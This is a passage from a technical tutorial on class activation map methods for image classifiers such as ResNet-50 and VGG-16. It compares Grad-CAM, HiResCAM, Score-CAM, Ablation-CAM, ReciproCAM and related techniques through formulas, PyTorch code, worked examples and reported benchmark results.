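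The user can cover parts of the picture to find which areas influenced one activation. This code makes 49 copies, each with a different 32×32 square set to the average colour, and adds an unchanged copy for comparison. It needs the hook from the batch listing to be registered again.

```python
copies = image.repeat(50, 1, 1, 1)                 # (50, 3, 224, 224)
for n in range(49):
    r, c = divmod(n, 7)
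    copies[n, :, 32*r:32*r+32, 32*c:32*c+32] = 0   # 0 is the average colour

with torch.no_grad():
    model(copies)
values = captured["maps"].detach()[:, channel, row, col]
change = (values[49] - values[:49]).reshape(7, 7)
```

High values in `change` mark the squares that lowered the activation when covered. If they surround the chosen position, you can reasonably read the feature map as a rough map of the picture. If a distant square has a large effect, the bright spot partly reflects something elsewhere. Negative values mean that covering a square raised the activation, either because its contents were suppressing the channel or because the channel responds to the edges of the grey patch. Repeating the test with blurred squares can help distinguish these two causes.

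## Weighting feature maps by gradients

Since a bright feature map can belong to a channel that hardly affects the class score, class activation methods multiply each map by a weight and add up the results:

heatmap(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in row i and column j, and wₖ is the channel's weight. The methods below differ mainly in how they calculate the weight, and two of them, HiResCAM and LayerCAM, use a separate weight at every position. Nearly all of them need only the maps and gradients that the previous section's batch listing collects, so switching between them takes a line or two of code.

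### CAM uses the classifier's own weights

ResNet-50 computes the logit for class c from the averages of its final maps:

z_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Z is the number of positions (49), wₖ is the class's weight for channel k, and b_c is a constant. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so we can add over the channels first:

z_c = b_c + (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) ]

The part in square brackets is the original class activation map (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues. Dividing its value at a position by 49 gives that position's exact contribution to the logit.

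Suppose three channels have the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for "beagle". At a position where their activations are 3, 1 and 2, the map is 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.5, which adds 0.03 to the logit. At a position where only the second channel is active, with a value of 5, the map is −1, which lowers the logit by 0.02.

The derivation fails for a VGG network because it flattens its final feature maps and passes them through three fully connected layers with ReLUs in between, so it has no single weight linking each channel to a class.

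### Grad-CAM averages the gradients

Grad-CAM calculates a weight for each channel by averaging the gradient of the logit over all positions:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂z_c/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a partial linearisation of the network, which approximates everything after the target layer as a linear function with one coefficient per channel. The score can be any differentiable output, such as the score for a word in an image caption.

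The final ReLU removes negative values, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to belong mostly to other classes. They found that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and located objects less well. The negative values can still be useful for debugging. If a model scores a beagle too low, they may show which part of the picture lowered the score.

The Grad-CAM paper tested how well the maps locate objects by keeping values above 15% of each map's maximum and drawing a box around the largest remaining region. With one guess per ImageNet picture, the localization error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 57.2% for CAM on a modified VGG-16. A wrong class also counts as an error, and the modified network misclassified more pictures (33.4% against 30.4%), so the difference doesn't show that Grad-CAM's maps were better. With five guesses, CAM had a slightly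 lower error rate, 45.1% against 46.4%.

### What the averaging can hide

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes a problem with averaging the gradients. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by one number, which can scale the map or flip its sign but can't change one part relative to another. If the later layers use a channel differently in different places, the heatmap doesn't show it.

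For example, a network might have two 2×2 feature maps that feed one linear layer directly, with no pooling or bias. The gradient at each position is then the layer's weight for that position.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient for map 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient for map 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
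| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The score is 4×1 + 2×1 + 2×(−1) = 4. The average gradient is 0.25 for map 1 and 0 for map 2, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is a quarter of map 1. It has the same value at the bottom right as at the top left, although the bottom right has no effect on the score. It also leaves out the top right, which adds 2 to the score.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

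heatmap(i, j) = Σₖ ∂z_c/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, its four values add up to the score. Setting both activations at a position to zero would lower the score by exactly the value at that position. For display, a ReLU usually sets the −2 to zero.

### Why three methods agree on ResNet-50

At the last layer of a network such as ResNet-50, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same heatmap. The proof takes three steps:

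1. In the formula for the logit, each activation Aₖ(i, j) appears once, multiplied by wₖ/Z. Its gradient is therefore wₖ/Z, which is the same at every position.
2. Grad-CAM averages Z copies of wₖ/Z and gets wₖ/Z. Its heatmap before the ReLU is (1/Z) · Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j).
3. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by wₖ/Z, which gives the same expression.

CAM's map is Z times larger, but dividing each map by its maximum removes this factor. If the user applies a ReLU to one map, the others need it too.

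Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree at this layer for other scores, such as a probability or a difference between logits. The gradient of such a score is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, which are the same at every position. Draelos and Carin list GoogLeNet and DenseNet as other networks where the three methods agree.

The proof applies to the output of `layer4` but not to the output of `layer4.2.conv3`. A ReLU comes between the two and blocks the gradient at some positions, so at `conv3` the gradient varies across the grid and the methods give different results.

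### LayerCAM, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

LayerCAM is HiResCAM with negative gradients set to zero before the multiplication, which can give a different result from removing negative values at the end. Suppose the target class is a flower, and at a position on a cat one channel contributes +5 and another −5. HiResCAM gives 0 there, but LayerCAM gives 5 because it drops the negative contribution before summing the channels.

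Cai shows this kind of error in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The target class is "yellow lady's slipper", to which the model gave the lowest probability. A good map should highlight neither animal, but methods with a ReLU inside the sum can still highlight them. Cai therefore argues for applying the ReLU only at the end.

XGrad-CAM gives each channel one weight, like Grad-CAM, but its average gives more influence to positions where the channel is active:

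wₖ = Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here g is the gradient. Before the ReLU, the heatmap has the same total as HiResCAM's, since multiplying wₖ by the sum of the channel's activations cancels the denominator. The heatmap can still spread that total over the wrong locations, as the table below shows.

Grad-CAM++ has the most complicated weight. According to the documentation in Fernandez's code, it is:

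wₖ = Σᵢⱼ αₖ(i, j) · ReLU(gₖ(i, j)), where α = g² / (2g² + S·g³)

S is the sum of the channel's activations. The squares and cubes replace second and third derivatives. Cai notes that this substitution is valid only if the score is the exponential of the logit. Using the logit itself as the score wouldn't work in a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, because its second and third derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula would give 0/0.

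Cancelling g² makes the weight easier to understand:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ ReLU(g) / (2 + S·g)

Let S be the sum of a channel's activations and g the gradient at a location. When S·g is small, the Grad-CAM++ channel weight is about half the sum of the positive gradients. In ResNet-50's last maps, S·g equals the channel's class weight times its average activation, so a class weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.3 give only 0.15. Grad-CAM++ is therefore close to LayerCAM at this layer, and both keep only the channels with positive class weights.

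Eshghi and colleagues describe Grad-CAM++ as an attempt to cover objects more fully. In the two-map example, it covers everything:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Grad-CAM++ gives the bottom left, which lowers the score, as much credit as the top right, which raises it.

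This function computes all five gradient-based heatmaps. It can go straight into the batch listing, at the comment about combining maps and gradients:

```python
def heatmap(maps, grads, method):
    grid = dict(dim=(2, 3), keepdim=True)
    if method == "Grad-CAM":
        w = grads.mean(**grid)
    elif method == "HiResCAM":
        w = grads
    elif method == "LayerCAM":
        w = grads.relu()
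    elif method == "XGrad-CAM":
        w = (grads * maps).sum(**grid) / (maps.sum(**grid) + 1e-8)
    elif method == "Grad-CAM++":
        g = grads.relu()
        w = (g / (2 + maps.sum(**grid) * g)).sum(**grid)
    return (w * maps).sum(dim=1)              # (B, H, W), before the ReLU
```

The last two methods assume that the maps contain no negative values. On layer4 of ResNet-50, two checks are available:

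```python
hires = heatmap(maps, grads, "HiResCAM")
rebuilt = hires.sum(dim=(1, 2)) + model.fc.bias[classes]
chosen = logits.gather(1, classes[:, None])[:, 0]
print(torch.allclose(rebuilt, chosen, atol=1e-3))
print(torch.allclose(hires, heatmap(maps, grads, "Grad-CAM"), atol=1e-5))
```

The first line of output is `True` if the heatmap and the constant add up to the logit, and the second is `True` if Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. If either is `False`, the hook is probably on the wrong layer.

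Library versions don't always match the formulas. In Fernandez's code for Grad-CAM++, the line that should divide g² by the denominator has no effect, because selecting values with a mask in PyTorch makes a copy and the code divides only that copy. Each channel's weight is then the sum of the cubes of its positive gradients. At ResNet-50's last layer, a channel with twice the class weight of another therefore gets eight times the Grad-CAM++ weight, so a few channels can dominate the heatmap.

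### ShapleyCAM adds a second-order term

Cai derives a different weight from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are the positions in the grid. A position's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when positions are switched on one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

An exact calculation for 49 positions would need the score for 2⁴⁹ combinations, so Cai approximates the score with a Taylor expansion around the actual feature maps. Keeping only the first-order term gives HiResCAM. The second-order term changes the weight to:

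w = g − ½ · H·A

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how changing one activation alters the gradient for another.

For example, if the score is a × b, where a and b are activations at two positions and both equal 2, the score is 4. Each gradient is 2, so HiResCAM gives each position 4, for a total of 8. The second-order term halves the weights, so each position gets 2. This is the exact Shapley value, because the score is 0 with either position alone and 4 with both.

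ShapleyCAM averages these weights over all positions, as Grad-CAM does. The variant ShapleyCAM-H keeps a separate weight for each position, as HiResCAM does. Cai justifies averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. This is the main counterargument to Draelos and Carin, and it applies mostly to layers where the gradient's variation across positions is noise.

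The method never needs the full Hessian. PyTorch can compute H·A with one extra backward pass:

```python
maps = captured["maps"]                       # not detached
both = logits + logits.log_softmax(dim=1)     # Cai's score
score = both.gather(1, classes[:, None]).sum()
g = torch.autograd.grad(score, maps, create_graph=True)[0]
ha = torch.autograd.grad((g * maps.detach()).sum(), maps)[0]
w = (g - 0.5 * ha).mean(dim=(2, 3), keepdim=True)
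```

If the score is the plain logit, the last `grad` call would raise an error at layer4, because the logit is linear in the maps there and its gradient doesn't depend on them. The Hessian is then zero, so ShapleyCAM reduces to Grad-CAM. In a ReLU network, the second-order term comes almost entirely from the softmax part of Cai's score, so, as expected, the two methods give nearly the same results on ResNets.

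### A network that can't use the bottom of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested whether heatmaps highlight areas that can't have affected the score. They built a version of VGG-16 without its last pooling step, so its final maps measure 14×14. In the first fully connected layer, they held every weight for the bottom nine rows of the maps at zero throughout training.

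Positions in the top five rows can still respond to pixels below them, because their receptive fields overlap the lower part of the picture. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these fields back through the network and found that the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the score.

Even with the zeroed weights, the network learned to classify ImageNet reasonably well. It ranked the right class first for 66.5% of validation pictures and in the top five for 87.0%, compared with 71.5% and 90.4% for the same network without the zeroing. They suggest that accuracy fell only a little because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

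They then made two sets of pictures, each with one picture for each of 100 animal classes. Every picture has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden strip. For the first set, they joined the top of one validation photograph to the bottom strip of another. For the second, they used ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 to generate pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped them to fit.

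For each heatmap, enlarged to the size of the picture, they divided the norm of the hidden strip by the norm of the whole map. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values.) The table gives the averages as percentages:

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
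| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the highest class score when the heatmap masks the picture.

A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49%, because the strip covers 24% of the area and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's 22.7% means that values in the strip are typically about 0.4 times as large as those in the rest of the map. Grad-CAM therefore gave higher values to the part of the picture that the network could use, but it still gave substantial values to the strip, which the network could not use. The results also varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

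Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map. It doesn't use the class score or any layer after the target layer, so zeroing those weights can affect its map only indirectly, through what the convolutions learned.

HiResCAM scored 0 because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the next layer's weights are zero. LayerCAM wasn't in the test, but its formula would give the same result.

Despite HiResCAM's perfect score, a blank area in its map doesn't prove that the pixels there had no influence. They may have affected the network's output through feature-map positions higher up. The map was blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture, but the network could use pixels as far down as row 170.

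Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyzed an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the bottom half of the maps. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including the bottom half. This is not very surprising, because with random weights the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive values. The experiment on a trained network is much better evidence.

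Grad-CAM equals HiResCAM at the last layer of ResNet-50. The two can differ in networks that flatten their feature maps, as VGG does, and at earlier layers of any network.

### When HiResCAM's guarantee holds

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score, as long as the target layer's output goes into a single fully connected layer. The proof also allows average pooling between the two layers, because pooling of this kind is linear. The score must be a logit or a weighted sum of logits. If it is a probability, the heatmap's values do not add up to the score.

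The guarantee lapses for VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, and for earlier layers of ResNet-50. Some of it survives in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling. For small changes, such a network behaves like a linear function, so its logit is:

z_c = Σ gradient × activation + c

The remainder c collects the constants from the later layers and varies between images. HiResCAM still divides the first part exactly, but c may be large, and the values no longer show what would happen if a location were removed.

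Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(a + b − 3), where a and b are activations at two positions and both are 2. The result is 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each position a score of 2, and c is −3. But setting either or both activations to zero lowers the result by only 1.

The further the target layer is from the output, the more ReLUs between them can switch on or off. When applied to the input pixels, HiResCAM becomes an older method, gradient × input, whose maps are usually too noisy to tell classes apart. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend CAM on a network that supports it, or HiResCAM on a network that ends in a single fully connected layer.

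### Explaining the logit or the prediction

Even where the guarantee holds, HiResCAM maps for a logit share the weakness that Lerma and Lucas exploited in Grad-CAM. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) shows that one can add any pattern to the maps of all the classes without changing any probability.

Their remedy, ContrastiveCAM, subtracts one class's HiResCAM map from another's. Suppose a model has only two classes, and these are their maps:

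| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Other class | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The top left is the brightest part of the predicted class's map, but it raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted. The logits differ by 2 in total, which gives the predicted class a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.

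With more than two classes, there is one difference map for each other class, and together these maps determine the probability. Setpal and Liu also average them into a single map, which is easier to display but no longer determines the probability. Their formula assumes a final layer without bias terms. Torchvision's ResNet-50 has them, so the user would have to add the difference between the two classes' bias terms to each map's total.

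They present the link between map and logit as an advantage over DiffGradCAM, which makes the same subtraction with Grad-CAM maps. This is correct for networks in general. But on an ordinary ResNet-50, the main network in their experiments, their maps and Grad-CAM maps are identical before the ReLU and any rescaling, so the subtraction gives the same result.

Setpal and Liu also claim that a position where every difference map is zero does not influence the prediction. This is true of the feature-map position, but the pixels underneath it may still matter, as in the network with the hidden strip.

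They also used the maps in training, by penalising large differences outside the object. In a dataset of land birds and water birds, this cut the share of the map that fell on the background from 46% to 13%. Accuracy rose from 42% to 73% on birds with the wrong background, but fell from 99% to 94% on birds with their usual background. The improvement suggests that the maps track something the model relies on. But the training needed outlines of the birds, and another method that used the same outlines without attribution maps reached almost the same accuracy, 72.7%.

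### How the methods compare in practice

People tend to prefer Grad-CAM's heatmaps to HiResCAM's, though Grad-CAM's are less exact. Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, so that the two methods would give different maps. Five online workers compared the heatmaps in each of 250 pairs from the ResNet variant. For most of the 20 object classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%.

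Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM's, at 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet variant. But since HiResCAM is exact for these networks, the higher overlap means Grad-CAM spread its highlight over parts of the object that the model hadn't used. In chest scans, this kind of spreading made a model seem to base lung findings on the heart and the body wall.

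Draelos and Carin also measured each method's distance from the locations the model used. For Grad-CAM, it was between 0.63 and 3.03, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM, it was 0 by definition, because they calculated the correct locations the same way HiResCAM does.

*Beyond Occlusion* (2025) compared fast heatmaps for a prostate cancer classifier with maps made by covering parts of the tissue image. HiResCAM's heatmaps agreed well with those maps, but CAM and Grad-CAM++ did better in a test that removed large parts of the image. A pathologist who reviewed maps for 87 slides found that HiResCAM responded more than CAM to certain arrangements of cell nuclei and produced many more false positives, meaning highlighted areas that the pathologist didn't consider cancerous. The classifier may still have used those areas, so the false positives are stronger evidence against using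 HiResCAM to find tumours than against using it to explain the model.

Cai's ImageNet test, which the section on choosing a layer described for Grad-CAM alone, also covered the other methods. Each figure is the average percentage drop in confidence after darkening the highlighted areas, so higher is better:

| Method | ResNet-50, before pooling | ResNet-50, last convolution | VGG-16, before pooling |
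|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 14.36 | 14.26 | 15.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.82 | 38.37 | 38.68 |
| HiResCAM | 43.82 | 37.35 | 35.66 |
| XGrad-CAM | 43.82 | 24.07 | 40.24 |
| LayerCAM | 43.59 | 36.29 | 37.65 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.60 | 35.80 | 38.00 |
| ShapleyCAM | 43.84 | 38.38 | 38.76 |

Before ResNet-50's pooling step, the first three methods are equal, as proved above, and the rest are so close that the choice hardly matters. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are nearly equal, as expected from their formulas.

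XGrad-CAM does badly at the last convolution, probably because the activations there haven't been through a ReLU. A channel's positive and negative activations can nearly cancel, and dividing by their sum then gives a huge weight. On VGG-16, where the activations are taken after a ReLU, XGrad-CAM has the best score.

HiResCAM has the lowest score on VGG-16 apart from random weights. Part of the reason may be that its maps had a lower average value (0.28, compared with 0.30 for Grad-CAM and 0.31 for XGrad-CAM), so the test darkened less of the picture. HiResCAM has no guarantee on VGG-16, so its low score doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin's proof. For networks without the guarantee, it's worth computing both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which takes no extra passes, and covering the areas where they disagree to see whether the score changes.

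## Changing activations or gradients with hooks

Some methods use a hook to make a large change to the activations, then measure the network's new score instead of relying on a gradient. Ablation-CAM, ReciproCAM and information-bottleneck attribution change the feature maps this way, while Score-CAM changes the input image. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation leave the forward pass alone and change the values passed backward through the network.

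### Ablation-CAM removes one channel at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, weight each channel by how far the score falls without it:

wₖ = (y − yₖ) / y

Here y is the normal score, and yₖ is the score after a hook sets all of channel k to zero. The heatmap is the usual weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU.

The method is meant to deal with saturation, where a score has reached its limit and the gradient is zero, because removing a channel can still lower the score. Ablation doesn't help with redundancy. If two channels each respond to one of a dog's ears, and either ear is enough for the full score, removing either channel alone leaves the score unchanged. Both channels then get a weight of zero even though the score depends on them.

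The listing below continues the single-image listing. The hook multiplies the layer's output by a stack of masks to make many altered copies of one image's feature maps. The remaining layers then process the copies as a batch.

```python
def run_with_masks(layer, image, masks):
    def apply_masks(module, args, output):
        return output * masks            # one image in, len(masks) copies out
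    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(apply_masks)
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            return model(image)          # (len(masks), 1000)
    finally:
        handle.remove()

y = logits[0, k].item()
masks = (1 - torch.eye(2048))[:, :, None, None]      # each drops one channel
scores = torch.cat([run_with_masks(model.layer4, image, m)[:, k]
                    for m in masks.split(64)])
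w = (y - scores) / y
ablation_map = (w[:, None, None] * maps[0]).sum(dim=0).relu()
```

At layer4 of ResNet-50, none of these extra passes are necessary. Removing a channel lowers the logit by its class weight times its average activation, so this line gives the same weights:

```python
w = model.fc.weight[k] * maps[0].mean(dim=(1, 2)) / y
```

Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM weight channels differently. Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier. One channel has a class weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.3, and another has 0.1 and 2.0. Grad-CAM gives the first channel five times the weight of the second. Ablation-CAM gives the second one third more weight than the first, because removing it lowers the class score by 0.20 instead of 0.15. Both methods then multiply the weights by the activations to form the heatmap, so Ablation-CAM counts activation strength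 twice. Dividing each drop by the channel's total activation, instead of by the class score y, would give the Grad-CAM weights.

Dividing by y reverses the sign of every weight for classes with a negative logit, so the heatmap highlights evidence against the class.

In their supplement, Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the brightest pixels of each heatmap and measured how far the model's confidence fell. On ResNet-50, with 20% of the pixels, it fell by 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM. They had expected little difference because ResNet-50 has no hidden fully connected layers. On VGG-16, with 30% of the pixels, the drops were 38.9% for Ablation-CAM, 43.4% for Grad-CAM and 60.0% for Grad-CAM++. Ablation-CAM has a moderate advantage where the layers after the feature maps are nonlinear.

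### Score-CAM masks the picture

Score-CAM uses hooks only to read the feature maps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, describe these steps:

1. Run the picture once and capture the target layer's feature maps.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the picture by each enlarged map and run every masked picture through the whole network.
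4. Convert the resulting class scores into weights and add up the weighted maps.

If Sₖ is the score of the picture masked by map k, minus the score of a baseline picture, the weights are:

wₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The baseline has no effect, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves these weights unchanged.

Whether S is a logit or a probability matters much more. The paper's pseudocode uses logits, but its text recommends probabilities because the logit map for "tiger cat" in one picture also highlighted a dog. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this formula makes the largest weight at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest, and the heatmap would be close to a plain average of the channels. With logits, a difference of 5 makes one weight 148 times another. Comparing Score-CAM results requires checking which score the code uses and whether it applies the exponential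 formula.

Wang and colleagues argue against using gradients. In one of their examples, the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when they used its map as a mask. They also tested VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, hiding half of the pixels according to each heatmap. Confidence fell by 31.5% with Score-CAM's heatmaps and 47.8% with Grad-CAM's. This test somewhat favours Score-CAM because it gives the most weight to maps that keep the score high when used as masks.

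These maps are hard to judge by eye. In a photograph of a kite (the bird) beside a pigeon, Score-CAM highlighted both birds. Wang and colleagues presented this as a strength, but Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, considered it a mistake because a map for "kite" should leave out the pigeon. A better test would be to cover the pigeon and check whether the kite score falls.

### ReciproCAM keeps one position at a time

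Byun and Lee's own method, ReciproCAM, changes positions instead of channels. For each position in the grid, it keeps the activations of all channels there and sets the rest of the grid to zero. The class probability that results becomes the heatmap's value at that position:

heatmap(i, j) = softmax( g(A · Mᵢⱼ) )_c

Here g stands for the layers after the target layer, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 at the chosen position and 0 elsewhere. The method then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. The function from the Ablation-CAM listing can do this with different masks:

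```python
masks = torch.eye(49).reshape(49, 1, 7, 7)           # each keeps one position
kept = run_with_masks(model.layer4, image, masks)    # (49, 1000)
recipro_map = kept.softmax(dim=1)[:, k].reshape(7, 7)
```

If this method used logits instead of probabilities, its map at layer4 would look the same as the original class activation map (CAM) once both were rescaled. When only one position is kept, the logit equals the class's bias plus 1/49 of the CAM value at that position. With probabilities, the map roughly shows how the class compares with the average of all classes.

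Byun and Lee scored the methods with ADCC, which combines how well a map preserves confidence with how compact and stable it is. On ResNet-50, ReciproCAM scored 80.8, Score-CAM 78.1 and Grad-CAM 75.3. ReciproCAM beat Score-CAM because its maps were more compact, even though confidence fell further (15.7% against 8.6%). Its lead over Grad-CAM is harder to interpret because Byun and Lee took the Grad-CAM figures from an earlier paper. Part of that lead may come from rescaling, since ReciproCAM shifts negative values upwards while Grad-CAM removes them.

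Another advantage of ReciproCAM is that it doesn't need gradients. Byun and Lee note that gradient methods can't run on models exported to deployment formats such as ONNX.

### What the extra passes cost

Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. A method that tests each channel of ResNet-50's last stage separately needs about 2,048 extra forward passes. Byun and Lee measured the average time per image on an Nvidia RTX 3090, using 1,000 pictures:

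| Method | Work per image at layer4 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReciproCAM | 1 forward pass, with 49 copies through the last layers | 13.8 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 16.0 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 16.2 ms |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | several noisy copies, forward and backward | 77.3 ms |
| Score-CAM | about 2,048 extra forward passes | 2,039.7 ms |

At these speeds, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take 13 minutes with Grad-CAM and 28 hours with Score-CAM. Score-CAM is 127 times slower than Grad-CAM, rather than 1,000 times or more, because a GPU can process many masked images together. According to its PyPI page, pytorch-grad-cam has batched versions of both Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, and `cam.batch_size` sets the batch size.

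Ablation-CAM can take much less computation than Score-CAM because the layers before the target layer give the same result every time. The listing above runs those layers only 32 times, once for each group of 64 channels. According to a copy of pytorch-grad-cam's code on Hugging Face, the library stores the target layer's output but recomputes the layers before it. If the target is `layer4[-1]`, the only block this avoids recomputing is the last of ResNet-50's 16.

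Several methods reduce the number of passes by testing channels in groups. Eshghi and colleagues describe Ablation-CAM++, which groups the maps recursively, and Cluster-CAM, which groups them by clustering. Group-CAM similarly groups masks, though its maps contain some noise, according to *Abs-CAM* (2022). Any grouping risks putting two channels with opposite effects in the same group, where they cancel out.

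gScoreCAM avoids this by using gradients to select the most important channels and testing only those. Eshghi and colleagues report that it runs about eight times faster than Score-CAM on CLIP. But a channel whose gradient has vanished may never make the selection, which brings back part of the problem that Score-CAM was meant to solve.

### Adding noise to a layer

Information-bottleneck attribution looks for the parts of the feature maps that the network can do without. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mix each activation R with random noise ε:

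Z = λ · R + (1 − λ) · ε

A λ of 1 keeps the activation, and a λ of 0 replaces it entirely. The noise has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as that activation has over many pictures. For each picture, the method searches for the values of λ that minimise:

loss = classification loss + β · information kept

The first term penalises a low probability for the target class, and the second penalises every activation that gets through. For one activation, the information kept is:

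−ln(1 − λ) + ½ · [ (1 − λ)² + λ² · (R − μ)² / σ² − 1 ]

Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. At λ = 0.5, keeping an activation equal to its mean takes 0.46 bits, and keeping one that is two standard deviations from its mean takes 1.18 bits, so unusual activations take more bits to keep. The heatmap's value at each position is the sum of the bits over all channels there.

On ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues put the noise after the stage that torchvision calls layer2, which has a 28×28 grid. The hook itself is short:

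```python
alpha = torch.full((1, 512, 28, 28), 5.0, requires_grad=True)

def add_noise(module, args, output):
    keep = alpha.sigmoid()                           # λ, 0.993 at the start
    noise = mean + std * torch.randn(10, *output.shape[1:])
    return keep * output + (1 - keep) * noise        # ten noisy copies
```

The search takes ten steps with ten noisy copies each, so every heatmap needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the model. Schulz and colleagues blur λ during the search because otherwise the map develops a grid pattern. The setting β controls how much information is kept. If it is too high, noise replaces all the information and the probability of the right class falls to zero.

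If an area has zero bits, the network is guaranteed not to need the information there to reach its prediction. But Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use that information when there is no noise. In a picture with two dogs, for example, the search may keep one and discard the other. As with HiResCAM, the guarantee covers positions in the feature maps, not the pixels under them.

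The search can also remove evidence against the class. Schulz and colleagues found that the target's probability was usually close to 1 after the search, even if the model had been less sure about the original image. The heatmap therefore shows what is enough for a confident prediction, which may differ from what produced the model's original prediction.

They tested how well the maps locate objects, using 11,849 ImageNet pictures whose bounding box covered less than a third of the image. For a box of n pixels, they counted how many of the map's n brightest pixels fell inside. On ResNet-50, the share was 62% for their method and 47% for Grad-CAM. They also removed image tiles in order of importance and in reverse order, and measured the gap between the two score curves. The difference was smaller on this measure, with 0.572 for their method and 0.536 for Grad-CAM, and they had tuned their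 method's settings on it.

A faster version trains a second network to predict λ, so a new picture needs no search. It did worse on both tests, with 48% for the boxes and 0.536 for the tiles.

### Choosing a replacement value

All these interventions have the advantage of measuring an effect on the score instead of estimating it from a gradient, but the measurement applies only to what the hook changed. Ablation-CAM measures the effect of a whole channel, then attributes that effect to every position where the channel is active. This is why both Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted the hidden strip in the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, even though nothing there could affect the score.

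The altered activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training. If the score falls, it's hard to tell whether the change removed evidence or the network responded badly to unfamiliar input. ReciproCAM makes an extreme change at layer4 by zeroing 48 of the 49 positions. The channel averages are then typically about 1/49 of their normal size, so the probabilities it compares are usually tiny.

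The choice of replacement value affects both the result and its meaning:

| Replacement | What the change in score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the effect of the whole response | some channels are rarely zero |
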